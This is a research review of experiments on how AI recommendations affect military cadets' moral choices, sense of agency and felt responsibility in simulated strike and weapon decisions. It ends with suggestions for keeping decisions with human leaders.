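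Researchers can avoid the question with an implicit measure based on time perception. The gap between an action and its effect seems shorter to people who acted voluntarily than to people who were passive. Researchers have someone press a key, play a tone a fraction of a second later, and ask how long the gap was. They take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), people who could give someone an electric shock estimated the gap at 372 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 413 when they followed an order.

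Automation can have a similar effect. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) found that time estimates grew longer as automation increased in a flight simulation with 13 people. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave a computer. An operator who orders a robot to search a building may feel much the same.

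The implicit measure and the ratings often give different results. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026), a review, suggests that they capture different levels of experience, with the implicit measure reflecting an immediate link between action and result and the ratings reflecting a considered judgement. A cadet who presses the attack key may feel that the press caused the effect whether or not a computer advised the attack. When asked afterwards how responsible he was, he can also take the advice into account. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) points out that it is also unclear how much the time estimates reveal about responsibility in the ordinary social sense. Despite their bias, the ratings are more relevant for a unit that wants to know whether its leaders feel answerable.

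### Cadets as drone operators

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, tried out a drone-operator task on 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets saw a radar grid with allied troops and sometimes an enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking could endanger 10, 20 or 30 allies, each with a 10 to 50 per cent chance of being killed. With 20 allies at 30 per cent risk, an attack would kill six on average, one more than holding fire. With ten allies at the same risk, it would kill three on average, two fewer than holding fire.

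Each cadet worked with a basic display, with an added scale showing the risk to allies, and with a yes-or-no recommendation based on expected losses. Average stated responsibility was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The rating scale was centred on zero, so even 59 was well on the responsible side. Some of the drop may reflect a real decrease in the cadets' responsibility, because the machine was doing arithmetic that they otherwise did themselves.

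The recommendations barely changed what the cadets did. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94.1 per cent of trials with the basic display and 95.8 per cent with recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the next experiment, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets decided whether to attack. They did this without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. In some trials they had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, while others posed no moral conflict. In the trials with a moral conflict, the cadets' choices shifted with the AI's behaviour. The cadets rated themselves less responsible with either AI than without one, yet the implicit measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the trials with a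 moral conflict. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

The two agency results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Implicit agency was higher in hard cases than in easy ones, while stated responsibility was lower with an AI than without one. A cadet could feel closely connected to a hard decision and still assign part of the responsibility to the AI.

The implicit result is less certain than the ratings because the pilot found the opposite. Cadets in the pilot judged the gap to be about 27 milliseconds longer in the hard trials, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that a programming flaw may have distributed the real delays unevenly between types of trial. One delay of 800 milliseconds instead of 500 would raise the average of 15 trials by 20 milliseconds, although such random errors should largely cancel out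 across 31 people. The researchers also suspected that the radar grid was too abstract to engage the cadets' emotions.

Cadets may be unusual on this measure too. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) found that junior cadets and civilian students gave different time estimates, and that receiving orders affected the two groups differently.

For a unit of soldiers and machines, the shift in soldiers' choices matters most. Long before a mission, whoever sets how cautious an AI is can influence the decisions of every operator who will use it. A cautious AI might prevent a reckless attack, or it might leave allied troops exposed.

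### Fifteen seconds or four

In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without an AI recommendation. They expected participants to rely more on the AI with only 4 seconds.

Contrary to that prediction, the conference paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI support on how often people attacked. *Split-Second Decisions*, which seems to be a fuller account of the same experiment, addresses over-reliance directly because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI support made people more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase the effect.

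| | Pilot (2023) | Aggressive or conservative AI (2025) | Time pressure (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 cadets | Cadets | 36 cadets and officers |
| Support compared | Basic display, risk scale, recommendation | No AI, aggressive AI, conservative AI | No AI, AI recommendation |
| Stated responsibility | 84, 72, 59 (η² = .36) | Lower with both AIs | 75.2 without AI, 69.1 with it (η² = .25) |
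| Implicit agency in hard cases | Lower (η² = .21) | Higher | Not reported |
| Effect of AI on choices | No significant change in attacks | Choices shifted with the AI's behaviour | More wrong advice followed, but no more at four seconds |

(These η² values set other effects aside.)

Participants' ratings of their own responsibility fell slightly under time pressure, from 73.3 to 70.8 (η² = .18). In the conference paper, Salatino and colleagues treat this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but people can feel less responsible without relying more on the machine. Someone with four seconds to decide has less control over the decision than someone with 15, so the lower rating may be fair.

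Haste may still do harm. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis of attacks included only about 28 people, too few to rule out a modest effect. In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, cited by Salatino and colleagues, people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers reviewed the difficult scenarios beforehand, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack. The officers chose to attack 20 per cent of the time, while participants in the conference paper attacked in 60 per cent of the morally hard trials. If these were the same scenarios, the gap between participants and experienced officers was much larger than any effect of time pressure. Five officers are a small panel, but their answers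 suggest that units should consider who makes the decision as well as how fast it is made.

### When soldiers ignore the machine

Other experiments found that people resisted AI advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Australian trainee officers played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues. They watched short video clips of a person with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Each clip had a correct AI label, a wrong one or none, and the trainees decided whether to shoot.

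The labels had no significant effect on either the 54 trainees who saw clear clips or the 27 others who saw darker, blurred ones. Trainees who saw clear clips decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 75.9 per cent when they were wrong. For blurred clips, the figures were 69.4 and 72.2 per cent. (The paper attributes these figures to one of its two sets of clips, but their averages match the totals it gives for both sets.) Many trainees said they had stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

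The drawback of this independence was that trainees who could barely see the object gained nothing from accurate labels. They also stayed confident when they were wrong. The trainees mainly had to recognise an object and an intention in clips of about 20 seconds, which some found slow. The task therefore gives little indication of how soldiers choose between two harms when they can see the facts clearly.

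Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where collateral damage was high. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice. Unlike the participants in the Holbrook experiments, the Australian trainees could keep looking at the evidence, which may help explain why wrong labels did not sway them.

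### Three months with a robot adviser

Soldiers may respond differently to a machine they know well. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell et al., 2025), 62 US Air Force Academy cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser, which helped them gather intelligence and check targets, was a robot head with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

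Afterwards, each cadet faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. The cadets first chose without advice. They then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing civilians, and chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths even though more soldiers would die, and the cadets chose a third time.

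After the first recommendation, 30 cadets changed their choice: 20 of the 41 with a robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48 per cent). Twenty-eight of them changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice. Tossell and colleagues say the other 14 integrated the new advice into a lasting change. But only one cadet in the study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 finished more protective of civilians, and the first recommendation had almost no lasting effect.

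The cadets' return to their initial leaning is hard to interpret because they all received the advice in the same order. The second recommendation matched both that leaning and what armies teach about protecting civilians, so the cadets may have followed the adviser again or taken the chance to go back to what they already believed. Reversing the order for half of them would have helped to separate these explanations.

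The study also had no comparison group that answered three times without advice. Some people change their minds when they are asked a question again, especially if the repetition suggests that their first answer was wrong. Repetition alone doesn't easily explain why the answers moved towards the advice each time, but without that group nobody can say how many of the 30 changes the advice caused.

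The near-identical rates for robot and human are weak evidence of equal influence, because with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Tossell and colleagues planned to test whether the two advisers were equivalent but do not report a result. Wolff provides some support from outside the military, finding that AI and human advice influenced moral choices to a comparable extent. In one of Wolff's studies, however, advice to respect moral rules had an effect but advice to minimise total harm had little.

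Some cadets denied that the robot had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Very few in either group said they were simply following the adviser, and most gave reasons such as saving more lives or protecting the innocent. Asking soldiers whether they defer to a machine may therefore reveal little about its influence, because they can adopt its argument and sincerely present it as their own.

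The robot was a stationary adviser that gave its moral recommendations in writing. It didn't scout a building or share the cadets' danger. The study shows that familiar advisers can be associated with changes in moral choices, but it had no comparison group of cadets who had just met their adviser, so it doesn't show that three months of teamwork made the advisers more persuasive.

### Keeping the decision with the person

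A leader can record a first judgement before seeing the machine's advice. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) found that those who judged first copied fewer misleading recommendations. This isn't a complete safeguard, since Tossell's cadets also answered first and about half of them still changed their answers. But with a record, reviewers can ask in the after-action review what changed the leader's mind. The robot's disagreement alone is not a good enough reason, but new evidence can be, such as the camera showing someone behind the sofa.

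Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations together, but their experiment did not test this. If a display shows only "recommended: breach back wall", the leader has to work out what the recommendation leaves out. The display could instead show "back wall: two minutes less under fire; part of room unseen". A direct test would give one group of soldiers both arguments at once and other groups the same arguments one at a time, with the order varied between groups.

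Saying aloud who is making the decision has not been tested either, although there is indirect evidence that wording matters. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor on how people assign responsibility when an AI causes harm. People's judgements depended on whether the AI was described as an agent that advised or as a system that someone used to advise. The wording had less effect on people with experience of such systems. On the radio, "the robot says it's clear" presents the robot as making the judgement, whereas "I'm deciding to breach, and nobody has checked the left corner" identifies the speaker as the decider and states what is still uncertain.

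The named person also needs real alternatives. In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions open to people overseeing a system affected how much moral responsibility they assigned to the overseer. A leader who can only press "approve" may call the decision their own despite having had little choice.

Researchers could test the spoken statement with the Belgian drone task by having half of the soldiers say "my decision" and give a reason before they press the key. They should compare both the groups' responsibility ratings and how many wrong recommendations each group rejects, because a soldier can feel fully responsible for a recommendation without having examined it.
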